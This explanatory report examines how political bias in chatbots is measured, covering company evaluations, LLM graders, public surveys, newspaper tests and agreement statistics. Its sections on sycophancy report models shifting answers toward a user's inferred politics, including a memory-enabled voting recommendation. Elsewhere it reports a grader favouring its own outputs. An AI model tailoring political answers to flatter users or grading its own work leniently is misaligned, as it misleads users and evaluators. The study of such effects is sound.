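Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4's even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* describes two patterns that staff found when they read the disputed pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. It might say only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. In other pairs, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of both kinds that Claude failed.

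GPT-5 seems to have graded whether each user got an acceptable answer, while Claude seems to have graded whether the two users got equally good ones. If a chatbot wrote six well-sourced paragraphs supporting a wealth tax and three vague ones supporting a tax cut, it would have helped both users by GPT-5's standard, but helped one much more than the other by Claude's.

Claude's reading is closer to Anthropic's description of the test, which calls for similar depth and strength of evidence. But the rubric may support both readings. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) includes a version adapted from Anthropic's. In that version, the content of the two answers may differ as long as the assistant doesn't help one side and decline to help the other, but the grader should also consider evidence, persuasiveness and clarity. Its third option is that both answers are of the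 same type, "help/help or decline/decline". If Anthropic's wording is similar, GPT-5 had some basis for passing two helpful but unequal answers.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the two graders favoured different political sides, but their disagreement affected Llama 4 far more than the other models, which a general difference in strictness would not necessarily do. Llama 4 often gave answers on which the two readings differ, so its 66% depends on which reading the evaluator wants. A rubric could settle this by asking separately whether the model did the task for both users and whether it did the task equally well.

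### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI published its evaluation a month before Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, one each from a charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative perspective. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded".

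The grader, GPT-5 thinking, lists the problems it finds in each answer and scores it on five axes:

- user invalidation: dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- user escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate viewpoint when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
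- political refusals: declining to answer a political question without a valid reason

The grader gives a final score from 0 (no bias) to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI calls these worst-case scores for its older models. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The remaining bias was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

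OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what an objective reply looks like. Even these did not score zero, and OpenAI does not say what they scored, which makes the 30% reduction hard to interpret. Suppose an older model scores 0.10 and a newer one 0.07. The newer model has closed half the gap to the reference answers if they average 0.04, and all of it if they average 0.07. In the second case, any further improvement would mean scoring lower than OpenAI's own examples.

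OpenAI also leaves out the usual evidence of reliability. It gives no measure of agreement between GPT-5 and human raters, and reports no second grader or repeated grading of the same answers. It used the reference answers to check the grader's accuracy while refining the rubric, but doesn't give the results. Because OpenAI wrote those answers itself, the check could only show that the grader's scores match the company's own idea of objectivity.

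These omissions matter more when a grader scores one answer at a time. Anthropic's grader compares two answers, so an unusually strict or lenient standard affects both. OpenAI's grader judges how far a single answer is from neutral, and a different grader might define neutral differently.

OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may really go along with angry liberals more readily. But the liberal questions may also have been more provocative, since the two sets are not exact counterparts, or GPT-5, which graded the answers, may detect escalation more readily in left-leaning answers. Human raters from both parties could check whether the questions are equally charged, and a second grader could test whether GPT-5 has this bias.

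OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those about recipes and code. An amount equal to 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones if one answer in a thousand concerned politics, or 1% if one in a hundred did. OpenAI says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare, but doesn't say what share of traffic they make up.

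GPT-5 was the least biased OpenAI model on OpenAI's own test but ranked second from last on Anthropic's. Both results can be right. OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models. Its test also mainly measured how a model answers slanted questions, while Anthropic's mainly measured whether a model does equally good work for both political sides.

### The objection to self-grading

Both companies used their own models as the main grader. Andrew Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, calls the two evaluations serious and thoughtful but argues that companies should not grade themselves on ideological bias. He gives three reasons. First, a model may be unable to detect a bias it absorbed in training, much as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. Second, his research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that LLM graders' scores often differ from how Americans perceive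 the same answers. Third, the public is unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product, even if the verdict is correct.

Forum AI likewise wants evaluators that are independent of the companies and the government. It is building such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Hall discloses that Meta, the maker of Llama 4, pays him for advice on unrelated matters.

Neither company seems to have answered Hall directly. Anthropic came closest by running a check with GPT-5 and publishing its prompts and code so that others can repeat the test. It also concedes that other graders might give different scores. OpenAI says it hopes that describing its method will help others build their own evaluations.

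Anthropic's check partly addresses the first reason. If Claude strongly favoured its own answers, the Claude models would probably have scored highest, but Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher. Claude could still be favouring its own answers by a few points. If the bias comes from training data that Claude and GPT-5 share, GPT-5 may be no better than Claude at detecting it.

Hall's second reason applies mainly to ratings of perceived bias. Anthropic wants to know whether two answers are equally good. Readers who see one answer at a time can't judge that, so a gap between their ratings and an LLM grader's doesn't prove that the grader is wrong.

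The argument about trust is the hardest for the companies to answer, because higher agreement between graders wouldn't resolve it. Even if GPT-5 had agreed with Claude on every pair, Anthropic would still have chosen the topics, the rubric, the threshold and the set-up of each competitor's model.

### Self-preference in *Clash of Languages*

Amayuelas and colleagues measured self-preference with a version of Anthropic's test. They had 11 models write texts for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. To choose a grader, they had three of the models (Cohere's Command-A, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini) judge the same 2,419 pairs. For each grader, they compared the share of its own pairs that it rated even-handed with the average share of those pairs that the other two graders rated even-handed.

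Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the others did, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.9 to 16.4. Gemini rated its own answers 0.45 points less even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated its own 0.23 points more even-handed, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers rejected Command-A and chose Gemini.

Self-grading can therefore inflate a score badly, but doesn't always. However, the comparison doesn't separate self-preference from strictness. Across all 2,419 pairs, Gemini called 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2%, with Command-A in between. These figures are enough to estimate how lenient each grader was overall, compared with the average of the other two.

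| Grader | More lenient than the others on its own answers | More lenient than the others on all answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | +12.9 points | −5.7 to +5.7 | +7 to +19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.45 points | −11.3 to −5.7 | +5 to +11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.23 points | +5.7 to +11.3 | −11 to −5 |

Command-A still grades its own answers more favourably after this adjustment. Gemini seemed to have no self-preference, but it was much stricter than the other graders on the full set of answers and hardly stricter on its own answers. GPT-5.4 mini shows the opposite pattern.

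This doesn't prove that Gemini favoured itself. All three graders passed nearly all of Gemini's answers, so there may have been little for a strict grader to object to. In the main study Gemini also passed 98.8% of the pairs written by Mistral Large, so it did not give high marks only to its own work. But the adjusted figures make −0.45 weak evidence that Gemini grades its own answers the same way it grades other models' answers.

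The three graders agreed with each other less than Anthropic's did. Kappa was 0.61 between Command-A and GPT-5.4 mini, 0.28 between Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, and 0.20 between Gemini and Command-A. On refusals, Command-A's scores correlated negatively with the others' (−0.35 and −0.49), apparently because it read the scale backwards. A rubric like Anthropic's therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but these graders were smaller models working in many languages, so their results don't show that Anthropic's agreement figures were too high.

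Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini disagreed in a similar way to Claude and GPT-5 over Llama 4. In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the model as more helpful to the supporting side, while GPT-5.4 mini rated the help as equal. Amayuelas and colleagues examined 12 of these cases by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. In one type of case, the model had listed the arguments against a position, as the user asked, but then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini passed such pairs because both answers contained plenty of text. The sample was small and the researchers relied on their own reading of the rubric, but in both studies the OpenAI model had a lower standard for what counted as help.

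### A tilt that all graders share

A test for self-preference compares one grader with others, so it can't detect an error they all make. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs of essays, a chatbot's conservative essay leaves out the argument that conservatives find strongest. If graders from three companies all miss this, each will rate all 100 pairs even-handed. They will agree perfectly and show no self-preference, even though only 80% of the pairs are even-handed.

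Anthropic wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. An LLM grader can only predict whether conservatives would recognise their views in an essay. If the training data contain fewer or weaker statements of the conservative case, several companies' models could realistically make the same wrong prediction.

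In *Clash of Languages*, the main grader, Gemini, rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. In those pairs, the supporting side got the better answer 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where the supporting side is usually the left. All three graders agreed on the topics and the direction, but they disagreed on how common uneven pairs were. The result could reflect bias in the tested models or a bias the graders share.

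The graders' agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but Amayuelas and colleagues also counted outright refusals. They searched for typical refusal phrases and checked each match by hand. The models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. Three of the 11 models accounted for most of these refusals, so the count supports the graders' verdict more strongly for those three than for the rest.

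Evaluators could test graders more directly by planting flaws in answers. They could start with pairs of left-wing and right-wing answers that raters from both parties consider equally good, then make two copies of each pair, removing the left-wing answer's best argument from one and the right-wing answer's best argument from the other. An unbiased grader should notice both omissions about equally often. Partisans would have to choose which argument to remove from their own side's answer, because a grader that doesn't know what conservatives find convincing, for example, couldn't identify their best argument.

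## Audits by survey respondents, reporters and universities

People outside the AI companies have also audited chatbots for political bias, and in the largest of these audits members of the public rated the answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth College and Stanford University, asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. According to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), an announcement by Westwood's Polarization Research Lab, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the answers, about 18 each.

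Respondents compared two answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them, so their opinions of Elon Musk, for example, could not directly affect how they rated Grok.

### From judgements to a slant score

Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents said which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score for each model. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, a slant towards Democrats, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02.

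Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a slant towards Democrats, +1 for a slant towards Republicans and 0 for no slant. If raters see a Democratic slant in 37% of judgements, a Republican slant in 20% and none in 43%, the average score is 0.20 − 0.37 = −0.17. A model would get the same score if raters saw a Democratic slant in 17% of judgements and never saw a Republican one. The score therefore measures which way perceptions lean on balance, but not how severe the bias is or how much raters disagree.

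Respondents saw o3 as slanted towards Democrats on 27 topics and as unslanted on three. They saw Gemini as slanted towards Democrats on six topics, towards Republicans on three and towards neither on 21. Gemini's score is close to zero mainly because respondents found little slant, and only partly because opposite slants cancelled out.

Random error is too small to explain o3's score. Each model received at least 7,500 judgements (180,126 divided by 24), so on the coding above each score would have a standard error of about 0.01, or somewhat more because each person made many judgements. A score of −0.02 is much harder to distinguish from zero.

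Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents perceived four times as much left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. This ratio is imprecise because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

### How far the parties agreed

Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, members of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The parties differed more in how much slant they saw than in whether they saw any. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in each of five major models.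 Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three of them.

Many Democrats agreed with Republicans that the models were slanted towards Democrats. This agreement is informative because the two parties' likely biases point in opposite directions. If people simply saw bias against their own side, Democrats would have found the models slanted towards Republicans, so Republicans' political tilt alone can't explain the result.

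The size of the slant is less certain. Suppose Republicans give a model −0.25 and Democrats give it −0.05. A sample with equal numbers of each would average −0.15, but one with three Democrats for every Republican would average −0.10. Both averages would describe their samples correctly, so an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each party.

Agreement between the parties doesn't show where neutral is, because Americans of both parties judge answers against American politics. An answer that takes public health insurance for granted may look left-leaning to all of them but ordinary to a Canadian conservative. Agreement that an answer is slanted also doesn't show that it is inaccurate. One of the rated answers, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, included the claim that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness". Respondents saw this as left-leaning, which reasonably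 describes the position in the United States, whether or not the argument is sound.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall treat perceived slant as one of several criteria for judging a model's political answers. They don't think their respondents mistook plain facts for slant, because most questions were about trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle. But Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". A neutral answer may favour the status quo, for instance.

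Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality than other answers, even those slanted towards their own party. The direction of cause and effect is unclear, since people may call an answer slanted because they find it badly argued. In a separate, more convincing test, the researchers instructed models to be neutral, and respondents, especially Republicans, perceived less slant.

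The models could write more neutral answers but could not grade them as people did, and Hall cites this finding as evidence against self-grading. The models tested are now well over a year old. Because the survey data are public, anyone could have current LLM graders rate the same answers and compare their scores with those of Republicans and Democrats separately. This would test a grader's political tilt much better than checking whether it agrees with another grader.

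### The Washington Post's 30-word test

Surveys on this scale are expensive, and newspapers have used simpler methods. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a test that the Washington Post published in June 2026. The Post took its questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and asked six models to answer each one in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

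The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. The model endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college, for example. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers were still more often left-leaning. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave more left-leaning than right-leaning one-sided answers. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

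The Post asked every question five times to check whether the answers were consistent, and had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, categorise the results. The model's categories matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

That is very high agreement, but the task was easy because the position in a 30-word answer is usually explicit. The agreement also doesn't show whether the categories were right, because the small model applied the Post's own idea of what counts as left and right. The article mentions no second human coder and doesn't give the reporter's politics.

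OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room to add context.

### The same questions without the word limit

A blogger then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the results on an online forum. The Post's prompt produced results similar to the published ones. The blogger removed the word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally the questions that offered what the blogger calls a fringe position. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

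| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the rest of the system prompt mattered more than the word limit. Its instructions were to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not "give the essay a title". The blogger suspects that the word "essay" was responsible, since essays often argue for one side, but the experiments on single sentences were too small to settle this.

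Schaul notes that Westwood and Hall used the same prompt with a longer length limit, so some of the slant their respondents saw may also have come from the instructions. The respondents' ratings could still be right, but they apply to answers that ordinary users might not have received. The prompt's effect on those older models could have been larger or smaller than its effect on GPT-5.5.

Unlike the other steps in the table, the last one removed questions without changing what the models wrote. The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans don't support that, so a model that argues only against it isn't taking the Democrats' side.

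The published percentages are consistent with five answers per question and 19 of the 30 questions remaining after the exclusions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without the system prompt, 36 of them to the 11 excluded questions. The exclusions are reasonable in principle, but the blogger chose the 30% threshold after the Post had published its results, and a different threshold could have kept some of those questions.

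GPT-5.5 still leaned left on the remaining questions. It gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers, only the left's in 15.8%, and only the right's in about 3%. The test is also lenient because it only counts which sides an answer mentions. As a reader of the post pointed out, a model could list both sides' arguments every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy.

The blogger therefore had LLM graders apply stricter criteria, apparently to the same 95 answers from each model. The graders found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. When they judged each answer's overall position, they placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed.

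The same GPT-5.5 answers could be described as 15.8% biased if bias means leaving out the right, or 72.6% biased if it means favouring the left.

Most of the fall from 80% to 15.8% came from the prompt and the choice of questions, and very little came from disagreement between raters. The blogger's graders were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 original labels. The reporter, the small model and the newer grader all categorised the Post's answers in almost the same way.

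The two graders agreed less when the answers were longer. Claude Fable 5 accepted 84.89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial judgements. Most of the disputed answers came from the version without a word limit. There, Claude had accepted answers as two-sided if they discussed right-leaning ideas, even when they gave those ideas little credence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.2% of them. The blogger read 20 of them and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.

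These checks are more thorough than the Post's, but they share a weakness. The person who settled the disputes had designed the replication and was arguing that the Post had exaggerated, and both graders came from companies whose models were being tested. A group of raters that included conservatives and didn't know which version of the test each answer came from could settle such disputes more credibly.

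### An audit in users' own accounts

A prompt can also affect an audit by suggesting who is asking. Models often adapt their answers to the user's apparent views, which researchers call sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports on six models' answers to 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans were far apart. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

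An anonymous prompt may not be neutral either. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Audits that send questions through a programming interface may therefore measure how a model talks to auditors.

Researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts, as the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions about candidates, the Trump administration and election news through each participant's account.

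The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each grader saw the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory.

ChatGPT's answer varies each time, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the average difference between two answers from the same memory setting. The remaining effect of memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, and both had used memory.

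These are preliminary results, and the Princeton researchers say that the numbers may change.

### Whether graders can detect a tenth of a point

An average effect of 0.1 points would result if one answer in ten moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same. LLM graders can differ by much more than this, as they did on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, so using a different grader for each memory setting could easily have hidden the effect or created a false one.

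The Princeton researchers avoided this by having the same graders score all four answers, so a constant tilt cancels out when the answers are compared. If a grader rates everything half a point too far towards the Democrats, an answer that deserves +1.0 gets +0.5 and one that deserves +1.1 gets +0.6, but the difference is still 0.1. Random error averages out over many answers.

The graders' errors are a problem only if they depend on whether an answer used memory. This is possible because, although the graders didn't know which answers used memory, those answers might mention the user's church or trade union. If a grader took this as a sign of slant towards Republicans or Democrats, memory would seem to move answers towards the user's party even if the political content stayed the same. Two graders from different companies might well both make this mistake.

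The researchers could check this by asking the graders which answers used memory. If the graders could tell, the researchers could remove the personal details and have the answers graded again, much as Abboud and colleagues did with country names. The researchers found no substantial differences in the answers' sources or tone, which can be measured without a grader. That fits their view that memory changes what an answer emphasises, but emphasis is harder than sources or tone to verify without a grader.

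Individual scores can also change more than the average. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT's answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it, because with memory it recommended the Democratic candidate. Grader error matters much less in a case like this, since anyone can see the recommendation.

### What three lab volunteers can validate

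Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the same kind of adaptation in the laboratory and found far larger effects. They had 13 models comment on invented news events about American policy. The prompts included the user's political group (such as "Committed Conservatives"), the user's opinion, both, or neither.

Three LLM graders scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers averaged the scores. The description of the user alone moved all 13 models towards the presumed views of the user's group, by up to 9 points right and 7 points left. The models that reacted most to the description tended to react least to a stated opinion. One of them, Kimi K2.5, moved away from the user's stated opinion.

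The three graders ranked the models' baseline comments almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far a comment had shifted. When the prompt gave both the user's group and opinion, correlations between graders ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. Fu and colleagues chose 100 comments from this condition for a human check. Three unpaid volunteers from their lab, who had not worked on the study, rated the comments from −3 to +3. The volunteers' average ratings correlated with the graders' averages at 0.626.

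A correlation of 0.626 means that the graders' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' scores. With only 100 comments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.73. Random error in the volunteers' scores may have lowered the correlation, but Fu and colleagues don't report how well the three volunteers agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining variation comes from errors by the graders.

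The check does support the modest claim that the scores were not mostly noise. Comments that the graders placed further right also tended to look further right to a few people who had no part in the study.

The correlation of 0.626 doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size. In an example from the paper, a comment on air quality rules stressed the burden on small businesses but also called for a balance between the environment and local economies. The graders gave it +8.5, in a range the rubric reserves for answers that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. Many readers would probably call it mildly right-leaning. If the graders exaggerated the slant of every comment like this, their scores could still correlate highly with the volunteers' scores.

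The volunteers also rated each comment's position, but the study's main results concern how far comments moved from a baseline. Fu and colleagues assume that any bias in the graders is about the same in every condition and so cancels out. This is plausible, especially because the graders did not see the user's description or opinion, but the human check doesn't test it. A better check would also have people rate the baseline comment.

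Three volunteers can't represent the American public. The researchers work in Taiwan and don't report the volunteers' politics or how well they knew American politics. If all three shared a view of what counts as centrist, the results would not show it.

### Comparing the designs

| Audit | Who rated the answers | Raters' politics | What the design supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | 10,007 Americans | Known | How slanted each party's supporters find a model |
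| Schaul | One reporter and a small model | Not reported | Which sides a very short answer mentions |
| The online replication | Two LLM graders and its author | Not reported | How much the prompt and question choice change the result |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Two LLM graders | Not measured | Whether memory changes the slant of a user's answers |
| Fu and colleagues | Three LLM graders, with three volunteers as a check | Not reported | Whether a user's identity or opinion causes large shifts |

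Only the survey can show whether Democrats and Republicans perceive bias differently. The Princeton audit also recorded people's politics, but those people were users, not raters. It can show that Republicans received different answers with memory on, but not whether other Republicans would notice the difference.

The designs that use LLM graders are better at comparing answers under two conditions than at measuring how far a single model is from neutral. A survey with raters from both parties is better for measuring that distance, if the goal is to find out how slanted people think the answers are.

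The two approaches could be combined by having Democrats and Republicans compare pairs of the Princeton answers, one written with memory and one without. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would require roughly 800 pairs, assuming that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 1. People's scores are probably noisier, so the real number would be higher, but it would still be a small fraction of the 180,126 judgements in the survey.

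## What agreement statistics show and what they hide

Evaluators support their bias scores with percent agreement, kappas or correlations. These figures can't be compared directly, because the same ratings can look perfect on one statistic and worse than chance on another.

Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater score three answers for bias severity, from 1 (none) to 4 (severe). The lenient rater gives 1, 2 and 3, and the strict rater gives 2, 3 and 4.

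| Statistic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the raters give the same score | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance, with chance based on how often each rater uses each score | −0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Exact agreement beyond chance, with an estimate of chance that stays low when one score dominates | −0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales | How much smaller the disagreements are than they would be at random, with near misses counting less | 0.57 |
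| Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | How much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely one rater's scores follow a straight-line function of the other's | 1.00 |

### How to calculate them

Percent agreement is the share of texts that both raters score the same. It depends heavily on how close two scores must be to count as agreement. In the audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, counting scores within one point as agreement raised the figure from 24% to 88%.

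Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If P is the observed agreement and C the chance agreement,

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

To find C, multiply the two raters' frequencies for each score and add up the products. In the example, both raters give a 2 to one answer in three and a 3 to one answer in three, so C is 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.22. With P at 0, kappa is −0.29. Kappa treats a one-point miss like a three-point miss, which makes it better suited to labels such as "biased" and "not biased" than to severity scores. (A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.)

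AC1 uses the same formula with a different C. If p is the share of all ratings that give a particular score, C is the sum of p(1 − p) over every possible score, divided by one less than the number of possible scores. This C never exceeds 0.5, however lopsided the ratings are.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same text. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the dataset. On an ordered scale, the distance between two scores is the number of ratings that lie between them, plus half the ratings at each of the two scores. The example has one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4, so the distance from 1 to 2 is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the distance from 2 to 3 is 1 + 1 = 2. The observed disagreement is (1.5² + 2² + 1.5²)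 / 3 = 2.83 and the expected disagreement is 6.6, so alpha is 1 − 2.83 / 6.6 = 0.57. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each has scored only some of the texts. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variation in scores into three parts:

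ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + error variance)

In the example, the answers' average scores are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which have a variance of 1. The raters' averages are 2 and 3, which have a variance of 0.5. The strict rater is always one point higher, so there is no residual error, and the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

### Chance agreement in Anthropic's figures

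Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time in Anthropic's check, with a kappa of 0.55. These two numbers are enough to recover the chance agreement:

C = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.822

If both graders passed the same share of pairs, that share must have been about 90%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This fits the published scores of the six tested models, which average 89.5%. Per 100 pairs, the verdicts must then have looked roughly like this:

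| | GPT-5 passes | GPT-5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude passes | 86 | 4 |
| Claude fails | 4 | 6 |

GPT-5 passed about four of every ten pairs that Claude failed. This matters more for finding uneven pairs than the 92% agreement rate, which comes mostly from pairs that both graders passed.

AC1 for the same verdicts is much higher than kappa. Its chance agreement is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.90. A reader who saw only AC1 would think the graders agreed almost perfectly.

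Anthropic also reports 85% agreement between people on a similar task. If that task had the same chance agreement of 0.822, the human kappa would be 0.16. If half the pairs in the human task were uneven, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70. The actual human kappa is unknown. Comparing 92% with 85% is fair only if uneven pairs were about equally common in both tasks.

### When bias is rare

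Percent agreement rises as bias becomes rarer, even if the graders are no better at finding it. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of uneven pairs and wrongly fail 2% of even-handed ones, and their errors are independent.

| Share of pairs that are uneven | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The graders are equally skilled in both rows. Percent agreement and AC1 rise because nearly all the pairs are now easy passes. Kappa falls because many of the few remaining fail grades are false alarms, which the two graders rarely share. This affects political evaluations more as chatbots improve. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed 98.3% of Anthropic's pairs, so a broken grader that passed everything would agree with the official grader 98.3% of the time. It would have an AC1 of 0.98 despite a kappa of 0.

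Statisticians disagree about whether it is a fault that kappa can be low when raters mostly agree. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question, all three gave the same answer for 48 trials, but kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1, while AC1 was 0.881.

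The evaluators' counts suggest that the low kappa was a useful warning. One evaluator never answered "community", and the other two did so four and six times. Given that 48 trials were unanimous, those two must have both answered "community" on only one trial. The evaluators agreed closely on how common community trials were but hardly at all on which ones they were. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often raters give the same label, but it can be high even when they completely fail to identify the rare label. Kappa can be low even for competent graders when there is little bias to find.

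*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, and that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", don't apply to AC1. Switching from kappa to AC1 therefore doesn't make a grader more reliable, even if the number rises from 0.55 to 0.90.

It is safer to publish the full table of verdicts, as in the four cells above, and to test graders on a separate set in which about half of the answers are biased. That set is artificial, so it can be used to measure how well graders detect bias but not how common bias is.

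### Rankings and severity thresholds

The lenient and strict raters' scores had a correlation of 1 because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect correlation. It would also be 1 if the strict rater doubled every score. Anthropic's correlation of 0.86 between Claude's and GPT-5's overall scores would likewise be unchanged if GPT-5 had scored every model 10 points lower.

This doesn't matter for a ranking if the same grader scores every chatbot. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes a similar point about attractiveness ratings. Researchers who only want the highest- and lowest-rated faces need only consistent raters, but those who select every face above a fixed score need raters who agree on the actual numbers.

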